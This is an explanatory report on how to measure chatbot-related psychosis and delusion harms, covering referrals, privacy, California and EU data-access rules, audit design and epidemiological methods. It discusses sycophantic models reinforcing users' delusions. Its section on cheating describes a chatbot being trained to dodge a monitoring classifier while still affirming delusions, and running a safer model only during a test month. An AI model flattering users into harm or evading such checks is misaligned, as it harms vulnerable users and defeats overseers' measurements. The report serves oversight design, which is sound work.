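Those numbers are invented, and the true ones could support the opposite conclusion. A company could introduce its alerts in different regions at different times and compare how often people mention suicide, but this would not show what happened to people who stopped mentioning it. Letting users choose, as OpenAI does with its trusted contacts, reduces the risk. Software that only produces totals should also deter fewer people than a system that can contact someone, if users understand the difference and believe it.

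Referrals to the police carry the greatest risk for the user. A police visit may confirm a paranoid user's delusion, and it can turn violent. In February 2026 O'Leary promised Canada's government that OpenAI would work on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". OpenAI has since announced that it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown. Outsiders would need to know how many of those people the police considered dangerous, and how many were arrested, went to hospital or received a needless visit.

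Even the outcome of a single referral can be hard to interpret. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a second-degree felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas. The charge doesn't show that she would have hurt anyone, or that Anthropic was wrong to report her. Companies can reduce mistakes by having specialists review difficult cases, which O'Leary says OpenAI now does. They can also set a high threshold for reporting, though that risks missing someone like Van Rootselaar.

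### Proportion and later use

With the detector from the earlier example, reviewers would read about 11 harmless conversations for each true case. Sarah, a woman in the Pulitzer Center's article on OpenAI's reviewers, used to feel as if she "read people's diaries for a living". Privacy-preserving analysis avoids most of this reading, so it is much easier to defend as proportionate.

Stored conversations can also outlast the purpose for which a company kept them. The copyright case obliged OpenAI to keep chats that it would normally have erased. A hacker, a new owner or a government might want the same records for other reasons. Advertising gives companies another reason to reuse them. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI plans to let advertisers place ads in ChatGPT across Europe. Some advertisers would value a label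 that marks a user as lonely or desperate, so a company that creates such labels for safety should bar its advertising staff from using them.

A company can protect users from later uses of their conversations by deleting the text and keeping only the totals. But then nobody can check a suspicious total against the conversations, and a bereaved family may find that the evidence has been deleted.

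Together, the premises make a good case for counting poor replies in a random sample. The case for reading identified people's messages depends on whether the company can help them, and OpenAI has published little evidence that it can. A referral to the police needs the most justification, because it can harm someone who has done nothing.

### What developers cannot see

Even a company that searches all its stored conversations will miss those it has deleted, which matters because delusions can take weeks to develop. The Danish student who came to believe that he could protect Europe from tariffs became manic over eight weeks. If a company deleted conversations after 30 days, a reviewer who opened his account on the day he entered hospital would find only the second half. His beliefs would already be strong in the earliest surviving messages, so the reviewer might wrongly conclude that they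 were fully formed before he used the chatbot.

Temporary chats don't appear in a user's history, and the company normally deletes its copy after a short time. Classifiers can still check these chats as they happen, but users can't export them later and relatives can't find them on the user's laptop. Studies of stored conversations may also leave them out, as the 20 million logs did. If people use temporary chats for whatever embarrasses or frightens them most, those studies will underestimate distress.

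Encryption works differently for chatbots than for messages between two people, because the model has to read the text to answer. Some services encrypt the saved history with a key that only the user holds. Others also run the model inside sealed hardware that their own staff can't inspect. A classifier could run inside that hardware too, offering a crisis line and counting the conversations it flags. But nobody could read those conversations to check how many were false positives, so the count would be hard to interpret for rare harms.

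A chatbot that runs entirely on a phone or laptop can work without sending the developer any data. Developers have even less control over downloadable models, because anyone can copy them, change them and remove their safety training. If another company offers such a model as an online service, that company may hold logs, but the original developer doesn't. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update for everyone within about a day, whereas the developer of a downloadable model can't recall the copies.

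Private chatbots that don't monitor conversations also affect the rates of harm reported by services that do. If users with delusions move to a private chatbot because they believe someone is watching them, the service they left will report fewer cases even though no one is safer.

### California's SB 243 and the helpline count

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), will make some numbers public. It covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Trade groups complained that an earlier draft's definition would include general-purpose chatbots. The final law doesn't name any products, and its wording could still cover ChatGPT.

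Operators must have a procedure to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm for users, which includes referring anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must publish details of this procedure on their websites. From July 1, 2027, they must also report three things to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year:

- how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year
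- their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts
- their procedures for preventing the chatbot from responding about suicidal thoughts or actions

The office has to post data from these reports on its website.

The number of referrals doesn't measure harm. Suppose two companies each have 10,000 conversations in which a user mentions suicide. The first refers the user to a helpline in 9,500. The second notices the risk and makes a referral in only 2,000, and in 300 of the others its chatbot encourages suicide. California's figures would be 9,500 and 2,000, so the more dangerous service would look safer. The count has no denominator, and one person might account for 50 referrals. It also omits delusions that never lead to talk of suicide or self-harm.

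SB 243 also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the annual report is limited to the three listed items. The law firm Epstein Becker Green treats this duty as part of the procedures companies must describe (*Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*). Californians may therefore learn how a company measures suicidal thoughts but not what it finds.

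The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025) describes a July 2025 version of the bill that would have required more than the final law. Operators would have had to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot brought up the subject, and to undergo regular independent audits with a public summary. A coalition of trade groups led by TechNet objected that the reports and audits would be costly for general-purpose models without making users much safer. A later analysis from the Legislature shows that lawmakers had replaced both counts with the number of referrals, and the final law has no audit requirement.

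The lost figures would have been useful but ambiguous. Counselors often ask a distressed person directly about suicide, so a chatbot that "brought up" the subject may have been helping. A more informative report would include how many of a random sample of conversations about suicide contained a poor reply, who judged the replies, and how often the judges disagreed.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. But it doesn't require annual figures, so it will reveal even less.

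### Article 40 and ChatGPT

Under Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can obtain unpublished data from very large platforms and search engines to study "systemic risks" in the EU. The European Commission announced on August 31, 2026 that ChatGPT counts as a very large search engine (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). It is the first AI chatbot to come under the Act, according to Schumacher (2026) in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*.

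The extra duties don't apply until January 2027, so Article 40 gives researchers no access to ChatGPT's data in 2026. Even after that, it may not cover ordinary conversations. ChatGPT qualified because 159.1 million people in the EU use it to search the web, but someone who discusses a delusion all night might never trigger a search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and says it can investigate "any related system". Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as such a system, but nobody has settled the question.

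Researchers would also have to show that the harm is systemic. The Commission's list of risks includes effects on users' mental well-being, but a regulator might doubt that a harm to 1 user in 100,000 qualifies. At that rate, about 1,600 of 159.1 million people would be harmed.

Researchers apply to a national regulator, and the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides on applications concerning ChatGPT. Applicants must prove that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest, need the data and can keep it secure. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the company a formal request. The company can then appeal, ask for changes or seek mediation before it hands over any data, according to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* by the law firm Matheson.

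Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe applying for access to study political content on TikTok. They applied on October 28, 2025, the day the system opened, and were rejected on February 19 for failing five of the seven conditions. Although they worked full-time at universities, they failed the condition of proving that they were researchers because their documents were in the wrong language. They advise applicants to treat the application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

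By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications for data access, most of them about social media, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Accounts differ on whether any has succeeded. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in early September that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using such access to study Google. Less than two weeks later, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS gave a talk on the system. According to the notes on it in Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, regulators had approved no applications.

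Researchers could learn a lot about a chatbot without asking for anyone's conversations. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets the detailed rules, lists examples of data they can request, including the results of tests on new features and records of changes to moderation systems. If ChatGPT's chat function falls within the law, the test results could include some like those that led OpenAI to choose the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and the records could show when OpenAI moved a threshold for flagging self-harm.

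Under the regulation, companies can't use commercial interests as an automatic reason to refuse access. They can argue that the data doesn't exist or that encryption prevents access, so short retention periods and encrypted services also limit what researchers can get under Article 40. Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier* that the law never defines "data", and argues that platforms exploit this by offering only aggregated, predefined sets. Such sets would be of little use to a researcher studying how a delusion developed.

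### Audits, secure rooms and partnerships

From January, ChatGPT will also need yearly independent audits under the Digital Services Act. Auditors can contradict a company. In the latest reports, Pornhub's auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the company's reasons for again refusing to check every visitor's age and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe this case in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, but caution that the reports don't address whether companies are keeping users safe. The reports measure companies against the Act's own list of risks. Google's latest assessment adds unhealthy relationships with chatbots and the use of AI to think about suicide, but naming these risks doesn't establish how many cases occur. The audited company also pays its auditor, so the auditor has a reason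 to keep it as a client.

A secure room lets researchers analyse sensitive data without taking it away. They work on a locked computer, and staff check each result before it leaves. In a stricter version, researchers never see the data. They write their analysis using made-up records, send in the program and receive the totals. The OpenSAFELY service in England does this with health records. The EU regulation lets regulators require a secure environment, run by either the company or a third party. A third party is better for studying the company's own failures, since the company would otherwise control the room, the data and the checks on results.

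Companies can also invite outside researchers to study their data, as OpenAI did with MIT and Anthropic did in its pilot for outside teams. These partnerships can begin quickly and may include data that no access law covers. But the company chooses its partners and can decline to renew, so researchers who hope for more data have a reason to avoid embarrassing the company.

The company can also distort a study by changing its system without telling the researchers. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* cites Meta's partnership with academics on the 2020 US election as an example of how undisclosed changes to an algorithm can bias such research. If a chatbot company switched to a more cautious model during a study, the researchers might underestimate the usual rate of poor replies. A contract should oblige the company to disclose such changes and let the researchers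 publish without its approval. Funding that the company doesn't control would help too, but grants can depend on already having data, which costs money to get.

### A design that releases only totals

Suppose an outside team wants to know how often a chatbot reinforces delusions. The team defines this behavior, builds a classifier, and then publishes its analysis plan. At the end of a month, the company lists that month's conversations by number and publishes a digital fingerprint of the list, which would expose any later change. A random number from a public lottery then determines which 2 million conversations are sampled, so neither side can choose them.

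The company runs the classifier inside a secure system, where it flags 2,180 conversations. Two clinicians who work for neither side read a random 500 of these with names removed and confirm 41 as true cases. Precision is therefore 8.2%, which means about 179 of the 2,180 flagged conversations are true cases.

To estimate recall, the team adds 200 donated conversations that it didn't use to build the classifier. The software flags 180 of them, a recall of 90%, and leaves them out of the main count. Dividing 179 by 0.9 gives about 199 cases.

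| Figure released | Value |
|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 2,000,000 |
| Conversations flagged | 2,180 |
| Flagged conversations confirmed | 41 of 500 read |
| Donated cases flagged | 180 of 200 |
| Estimated rate | About 1 in 10,000 |

Chance alone could make this rate wrong by about 30% either way. Reading all 2,180 flagged conversations would narrow that margin, but it would expose more than four times as many private chats. The recall estimate is less reliable, because the donated cases are ones somebody noticed. If the classifier catches only 45% of the cases nobody noticed, the true rate could be almost twice as high.

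### How either side could cheat

A random sample represents only the conversations on the list it is drawn from. A company could leave out temporary chats, deleted chats or teenagers' accounts and still sample randomly from the rest. It should therefore publish the number of conversations in each excluded group, and an auditor should compare the total with the company's traffic records. The company could also lower the reported rate of harm by automatically splitting long conversations. If this turned 20 million ordinary conversations into 40 million while the number containing delusion reinforcement hardly changed, the rate would roughly halve even though no replies had improved.

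A company that knew the test month in advance could run a more careful model until the month ended. The team can prevent this by choosing the month after it has passed, provided the company still has the conversations. If the team repeats the study with the same classifier, the company could train its chatbot to avoid the phrases the classifier recognises while still affirming delusions in other words. New classifiers and another round of human reading would help expose this.

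Keeping the classifier secret from the company would also help, but the company has a good reason to inspect it. A dishonest research team could submit a classifier that flags only conversations mentioning a particular woman and her town, and a total of 1 would reveal that someone had discussed her. Withholding small totals wouldn't prevent this, because the team could request the total number of conversations about depression, then the number excluding those that mention her, and subtract. An independent inspector could examine the classifier on behalf of both sides, while the company limits the number of requests and adds noise to the totals.

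## Combining the sources: size, timing and cause

A study that releases only totals could measure how often a chatbot reinforces delusions, but not who went to hospital afterwards. Hospitals know who was admitted but seldom what the chatbot wrote. Every source of evidence has gaps of this kind:

| Source | People covered | Unit | Denominator | Chat available | Outcome known | Delay | Who controls the evidence |
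|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage analysis | Users of one company's chatbot | Conversation | Yes | To software | Rarely | Weeks to months | Company |
| Live monitoring | Users of one company's chatbot | Message or account | Yes, but seldom published | To software, and sometimes reviewers | Rarely | Seconds to days | Company |
| Reports | People who noticed a harm, or their relatives | Report | No | Seldom | As the reporter describes it | Months | Support groups, agencies, journalists |
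| Donated transcripts | Harmed people who kept their chats | Message or person | No | Yes | In part | Months or longer | Donors and researchers |
| Health records | Patients of one health service | Patient | Yes, but only of patients | Seldom | Yes | Months to years | Hospital |
| Court disclosure | People involved in lawsuits | Case | No | Yes, but often sealed | Yes, but causes disputed | Years | Companies, plaintiffs, judges |

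No source in the table combines a denominator, the full conversation and a medically confirmed outcome. Figures from one source can fill the gaps in another only if both sources count the same thing.

### Why 0.013% does not confirm 0.01%

At Vanderbilt, the notes on 28 of 215,712 patients described chatbot use that had worsened psychosis. Bergson and colleagues write that this rate, 0.013%, "converges with" OpenAI's estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These rates are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of patients, the second of users and the third of messages.

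The Vanderbilt rate covers about 176 weeks, so to compare it with a weekly rate, an analyst would have to estimate how many of the 28 patients were ill in a typical week. If each patient was ill for eight weeks, an average of 1.3 patients were ill each week, or 0.0006% of the total. That is about 120 times lower than OpenAI's rate for weekly users.

Other adjustments would narrow or widen the gap. OpenAI's figure includes people whose psychosis has nothing to do with a chatbot, whereas the Vanderbilt raters counted only patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to have worsened. Vanderbilt's notes probably miss many cases. Its patients were all receiving mental health care, so they were more likely than the average ChatGPT user to have psychosis. Nobody knows how large these adjustments should be, so an analyst could choose assumptions that make the two rates agree or differ a hundredfold.

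The message rate is even harder to compare with a share of patients. If healthy users sent twice as many messages and nothing else changed, OpenAI's 0.01% would fall to about 0.005%, but the number of people with psychosis and the rate at Vanderbilt would stay the same.

The Danish researchers found potential harm of any kind in 0.07% of the patients whose notes they searched. OpenAI reported signs of psychosis or mania in the same percentage of weekly users. The rate of severe reality distortion potential, which counts conversations with a bad reply, was 1 in 1,300 Claude conversations, or about 0.08%. These rates measure different things, and small percentages often match by accident, so their similarity is not evidence that the sources agree.

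Vanderbilt's result also couldn't have been evidence against OpenAI's estimate, because the two use different units. If Bergson and colleagues had found 0.13% or 0.0013%, that difference would have explained the mismatch. A better check would apply one definition to the same people in both sources, for example by asking new patients for permission to run OpenAI's classifiers on their chats.

OpenAI warned that its estimates "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users change, and that later measurements might not be comparable even with its own earlier ones. If it published a lower rate, such as 0.05%, readers couldn't tell whether a smaller share of users were in trouble or the company had changed its classifier.

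### Estimating unseen cases from two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, putting them back and later netting a second sample. If they mark 100 fish and 4 of the 80 in the second sample are marked, then about 5% of the lake's fish are probably marked, so the lake has about 2,000. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, with overlapping lists of people.

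Suppose a support group has a list of 100 people in one region whose psychosis a chatbot made worse. A hospital has a list of 80 such people, and 4 are on both lists:

estimated total = 100 × 80 / 4 = 2,000

The two lists contain only 176 separate people, so the method implies that more than 1,800 cases are on neither. But an estimate based on four matches is very imprecise. Allowing only for chance, the total could be between about 800 and 7,000 cases, and one more match would lower the estimated total to 1,600.

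*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* (Vuillermoz, Aouba and colleagues, 2014) applied this method to a charity's list of 754 deaths and 241 death certificates that mentioned homelessness. Only 27 deaths appeared in both sources, which gave an estimate of 6,730 deaths in total (95% confidence interval 4,381 to 9,079). Doctors were supposed to mention homelessness only if they thought it had contributed to the death. Psychiatrists make a similar judgement when they decide whether to record a patient's chatbot use, so their notes could be just as incomplete.

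The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on the other. Suppose the support group urges its members to see a doctor, and 16 go to hospital who otherwise wouldn't have. The hospital's list grows to 96 and the overlap to 20, so the estimate falls to 100 × 96 / 20, or 480, even though the true number of cases hasn't changed. If people instead join the group because they distrust doctors, the overlap between the original lists might be only 2, and the estimate would be 100 × 80 / 2, or 4,000.

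The sources of evidence on chatbots are linked in ways that would make estimates too low. For example, some of the Stanford study's donors came through the Human Line Project, so the overlap between the two reflects recruitment more than the number of people chatbots have harmed.

The method also fails when some people have no chance of being on any list. If 2,000 people might join a group or go to hospital, and another 3,000 tell nobody, the two lists give an estimate of about 2,000 instead of 5,000.

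A review of health databases, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, recommends using at least three lists, because analysts can't test for dependence with only two. But a third list may not be enough. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) examined lists of people in England who used heroin, other opiates or crack cocaine. The lists came from drug treatment, arrests and probation, and the courts and police often sent people from one of these to another.

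The three lists contained 192,551 people in all. Four statistical models fitted the overlaps perfectly, but their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rule for choosing a model would have picked the one that gave 927,000, which experts considered implausible. Researchers could not tell from the lists alone which model was right, because the models differed in their assumptions about people on none of the lists.

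Jones and colleagues call people whom one service sends to another "precaptured", because their second appearance does not help to estimate the size of the hidden population. They recommend basing the model on what is known about how people move between the lists. For chatbots, this means asking everyone who joins a study how they heard about it. In the invented example, the hospital could then remove the 16 people the support group had sent, which would bring the estimate back to 2,000.

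### One person on several lists

Matching people across two lists requires identifying details, but researchers often remove these to protect those people, as the Human Line Project did with its 185 reports.

Suppose a man fills in the Human Line Project's form, donates his chats to Stanford and sues OpenAI. Anyone who adds up the cases from all three sources will count him three times. His wife may also have sent in a report about him, and if the two accounts differ enough, the researchers may not realise that they concern the same man.

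The 185 Human Line reports, the 19 people in the Stanford study and the 33 coordinated court cases could represent 237 people if the sources don't overlap. The total is at most 185 if every Stanford donor and every user in the lawsuits also appears in the Human Line reports. The overlap is probably partial, since the reports mention only four suicides and many of the lawsuits concern deaths.

Hamilton Morrin, who led the analysis of the Human Line reports, is also the applicant for a study of anonymised health records at South London and Maudsley, an NHS mental health trust. The study will look at how often the notes mention chatbots and whether chatbot use seems linked to psychotic symptoms. The same person could appear in both datasets without Morrin being able to tell.

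Researchers can try to match people without names, but matching errors can greatly change the estimate. Vuillermoz and colleagues had to match deaths by details such as age, sex, date and place, and they left out 391 of the charity's 1,145 records because they couldn't find them in the national database. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities*, a study in Cambodia, notes that failing to recognise when the same person has been counted twice inflates the estimate. In the example of 2,000 cases, missing two of the four matches would double the estimate to 4,000, while wrongly matching four pairs of different people would halve it to 1,000.

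Coded identities would allow better matching. The support group and the hospital could use a shared secret key to turn each person's name and date of birth into a code, then send only the codes to an independent body that counts the matches. Both would need to code the details of the person who was harmed, because a mother who reports under her own name won't match her son's hospital record. They would also need permission from the group's members, who may have joined believing that nobody outside it would learn who they were.

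### Whether cases rose because the models changed

Three sets of dates seem to support the idea that a change in chatbots caused more harm in 2025:

| | Human Line reports | Vanderbilt records | Anthropic feedback data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Number of reported harms | Number of patients with AI psychosis | Share of rated conversations with potential for distortion |
| Date used | Start of the harm, as remembered | Date in the patient's notes | Month of the conversation |
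| Pattern | Concentrated in April to September 2025 | 24 of 28 after May 2024 | Sharp rise around June 2025 |
| Chatbots involved | Mostly ChatGPT | ChatGPT in at least 15 of 28 cases | Claude only |

The dates agree less closely than they appear to. Bergson and colleagues split their cases at the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, nearly a year before the sycophantic update. Some of the 24 later cases could date from the summer of 2024 and others from early 2026, when ChatGPT had a newer default model, so the split doesn't show a peak in 2025.

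Growth in use could explain the Vanderbilt pattern without any change in the models. If chatbot use had doubled every year and the risk per user had stayed the same, about 23 of the 28 cases would have fallen after GPT-4o's release. The researchers found 24. There are too few patients to tell whether the model was more dangerous or more people were using it.

Growth could also explain some of the Human Line pattern, and so could the survey's dates, which ran from August 2025 to February 2026. Someone harmed in early 2024 would have had to come across the project more than a year later and still want to describe what happened. Someone who fell ill in December 2025 might not have recognised the illness before the survey closed, since *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* reports that symptoms lasted a median of four months. People harmed in the spring and summer of 2025 had time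 to recover, and their experience was still recent. The survey could therefore show a peak in those months even if the rate of harm had been constant.

Only 86 of the 185 accounts give a date for the start of the harm, so the other 99 could also change the picture.

Anthropic's series, by contrast, measures the share of conversations that are troubling, not the number of cases. If twice as many people used Claude in the same way, the number of troubling conversations would double but their share would stay the same. Growth can raise the share only if it changes who uses Claude, what they discuss or who rates the conversations. Sharma and colleagues consider several such changes possible, as an earlier section explained.

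The study also found that signs of actualised disempowerment, such as a user acting on a false belief, became more common in the summer of 2025 and then less common towards the end of the year. A steady increase in users' trust would not by itself explain the fall, but a change in the model or in which users gave feedback might.

OpenAI's April update can't have directly caused the rise in Anthropic's data, which comes from conversations with Claude. Anthropic released new models in May, so both companies might have made their chatbots riskier at about the same time. Users might also have brought new habits from one chatbot to another, or news stories might have encouraged them to discuss similar ideas. The rise is not independent confirmation that GPT-4o harmed people.

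The April update was available for only a few days, too short to explain harms that began over a six-month period. But GPT-4o stayed in use after OpenAI withdrew the update, and *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* notes that ChatGPT also gained memory across chats that April. If harms did become more common, sycophancy, memory or both could have been responsible.

In the Stanford replay tests, GPT-4o produced delusional content about three times as often as GPT-5.4 in the same conversations. This is better evidence of a model effect than these dates, because neither growth in use nor publicity can explain the difference. The tests show that the choice of model affects the replies, but they do not measure how many people the worse replies made ill.

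More detailed dates could help separate the explanations. If a change to ChatGPT increased harm, more cases should begin after the change among ChatGPT users, but not among users of chatbots that stayed the same. Growth in use should raise each chatbot's cases roughly in line with its number of users. Publicity should bring a burst of reports just after a major story, many of them about harms that began months earlier. To test this, researchers would need to know, for each case, when the harm began, when it was reported and which model was involved. They would also need monthly user numbers from the companies.

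### People who would have become ill anyway

Some people who use chatbots would develop psychosis even if chatbots were harmless. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, combined studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and estimated that 26.6 in every 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. Applied to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025, that gives:

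800,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 = about 213,000 people a year

That is about 4,100 people a week. The 95% confidence interval for the rate corresponds to 176,000 to 254,000 people a year. A study in eastern England, *Association of Environment With the Risk of Developing Psychotic Disorders*, found a rate of 31.2 per 100,000, which would mean about 250,000 a year.

The true figure could lie outside this range. Jongsma and colleagues drew 79% of their studies from Europe and only 6% from Asia, while ChatGPT has users worldwide. Rates varied about tenfold between settings. Studies that used whole-population registers found about 2.5 times as much schizophrenia as those that counted people arriving at clinics. ChatGPT's users also differ from the general adult population in age and health, and some are under 18. The calculation therefore shows only that the expected number is probably in the hundreds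 of thousands.

The calculation covers only regular users, so all of these people would have used ChatGPT around the time they became ill. If 1% of them discussed their delusions with it at length, about 2,100 people a year would have alarming transcripts even if ChatGPT had not made anyone ill. A few hundred reports therefore can't show that chatbots have increased the number of people who develop psychosis.

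The large expected number doesn't show that chatbots are safe either. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 10%, another 21,000 people would develop psychosis each year. The total would be about 234,000, still within the range expected without any effect. Statistics for a single region might also not reveal the increase. A region with 1.4 million adults would normally have about 372 new cases a year. A 10% increase would add 37, but chance alone could move the number by about 38 in either direction.

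OpenAI estimates that 560,000 users a week show signs of psychosis or mania. That is far more than the 4,100 who become ill for the first time each week, but it includes people who have been ill for years, so the gap isn't evidence of an epidemic. If 4 million ChatGPT users already have a psychotic illness and 14% of them mention their symptoms in a given week, they would account for all 560,000.

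A count of new illnesses would also miss some of the harm that chatbots may cause. According to UCSF, Karthik Sarma is considering three possibilities. Heavy chatbot use could be a symptom of psychosis, it could bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or it could make an illness start sooner or become more severe. Only the second would add to the number of people who ever become ill. If a chatbot worsened an illness that would have needed only a few clinic visits, and this led to a man losing his job and his marriage, the number of new cases would be the same.

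### Comparing users who get a new model at different times

A company could test whether a model affects users' health by giving it to a random tenth of them a month before everyone else. Publicity and growth in use during that month would affect both groups equally. The company should analyze users in their original groups even if they switch to another chatbot, because those who leave because they dislike the new model may differ from those who stay.

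This would avoid the ethical problem of deliberately giving distressed people a sycophantic chatbot, provided the company believed the new model was at least as safe as the old one. If it already had good evidence that either model was dangerous, it should withdraw that model instead of waiting for results.

New cases of psychosis are so rare that researchers would need to follow about 6.5 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference. Following a tenth of ChatGPT's users for one month would provide about as much observation time. But the Danish student's mania took eight weeks to develop, so if cases like his are typical, many would appear only after everyone had the same model. Waiting longer before giving everyone the same model would help, as would studying a more common outcome, such as users writing that they had stopped sleeping.

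The company would also need to know who became ill. It could ask volunteers for permission to link their accounts to health records, but fewer people would take part, and those with paranoid delusions might be especially likely to refuse.

OpenAI released the April 2025 update too quickly for such a comparison. But if it randomly assigned users to candidate versions in its tests before the release, and still has the records, it could check whether the users given version HH went on to show more signs of distress.

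### Comparing each person with themselves

Researchers can remove the effect of many differences between people by comparing two periods in the same person's life. Suppose they study the chat logs of 200 patients who entered hospital with psychosis. For each patient, they compare the two weeks before admission with two weeks three months earlier. 60 patients used a chatbot heavily only in the later period, and 15 only in the earlier one. The other 125 used one heavily in both periods or in neither, so they don't affect the odds ratio, which is 60/15, or 4.

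A patient's genes and childhood are the same in both periods, so they can't explain the difference, but early mania might. Someone who no longer sleeps has more hours to spend with a chatbot. Similarly, Sarma's patient with bipolar disorder takes a lot of showers at the start of a manic episode. The showers would also produce a high odds ratio, though they don't cause the mania.

Researchers could look for the same pattern in an activity that is unlikely to cause psychosis, such as watching cooking videos. If video watching at night rose as much as chatbot use, both increases would probably reflect lost sleep. Researchers could also examine the weeks before the first symptom instead of the weeks before admission, although families and doctors often disagree about when an illness began.

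Researchers could also study a change that the patient didn't choose. If the company replaced its model in the middle of the month, they could check whether users' delusions tended to get worse after the switch, at whatever stage of the illness it came. Chatting all night may itself be a symptom, so it is harder to interpret than a model release, whose date doesn't depend on the user's illness.

The comparison should cover patterns of use as well as bad replies. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Sarma describes a colleague's patient who worries about her health and gives ChatGPT the same prompt 20 times a day. Each answer is suitably reassuring, but the repetition could worsen her anxiety.

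### Matched controls

The healthy users in the control group proposed earlier for the transcript studies have to resemble the people who became ill, especially in age. In eastern England, the median age of people first seeking care for psychosis was 23.8, and young adults may also use chatbots more than older people.

Suppose 60% of people in their twenties and 20% of people in their sixties use chatbots, and that chatbots have no effect on psychosis. Researchers who compared psychosis patients in their twenties with healthy people in their sixties would find an odds ratio of (60/40) / (20/80), or 6. If they compared the patients with healthy people of the same age, the odds ratio would be 1.

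Matching patients with healthy volunteers by age and sex wouldn't be enough if lonely people were more likely both to use chatbots and to become ill. Researchers would have to measure loneliness before the illness began, because people can lose friends as a result of psychosis. They should also avoid relying on people's memories of their chatbot use, since a patient who has read about AI psychosis has more reason than a healthy volunteer to remember a strange conversation. Dated chat logs would solve that problem for conversations that people hadn't deleted.

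### The study linking chat logs to health records

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and Stanford plan to provide some of this evidence by comparing patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records. By the fall of 2026, according to UCSF Magazine, the team was inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatry and behavioural health clinics to send in their logs. It had not yet reported results.

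The team wants to know whether people write differently when they are depressed, manic or psychotic, for example by using different words or writing more. It also plans to examine conversations that seem unusual or unsafe. With dated messages and medical records for the same person, researchers could check whether a patient had stopped sleeping before the long conversations began, and whether a delusion appeared first in the patient's messages or in the chatbot's replies. They could also check for drug use and earlier episodes.

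The order of events would narrow the possible explanations but wouldn't establish which one is right. If a man's first delusional message came before any encouragement from the chatbot, the chatbot probably didn't start the delusion, but it could still have made it worse. If the encouragement came first, he might already have had symptoms that didn't appear in his messages or medical record.

Everyone in the study will be a patient at the university's clinics, so the researchers can't compare them with chatbot users who never needed care unless they recruit some. They can still compare patients with different illnesses, and follow the same patient through periods of sickness and health. Patients who distrust their doctors or regret their conversations may decline to take part.

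Sarma hopes the study will find signs in the logs that could predict a crisis. Companies might use these signs to restrict access to a chatbot or alert a child's parents. Signs that predict crises well among psychiatric patients would need another test on ordinary users, because crises are much rarer among ordinary users. Sarma's group is also developing a questionnaire on problematic chatbot use, with questions about whether people can still complete tasks without a chatbot and whether they prefer its company to that of friends or family. If several clinics used the same questions before and after patients became ill, researchers could compare the clinics' results without relying on what each doctor happened to write down.
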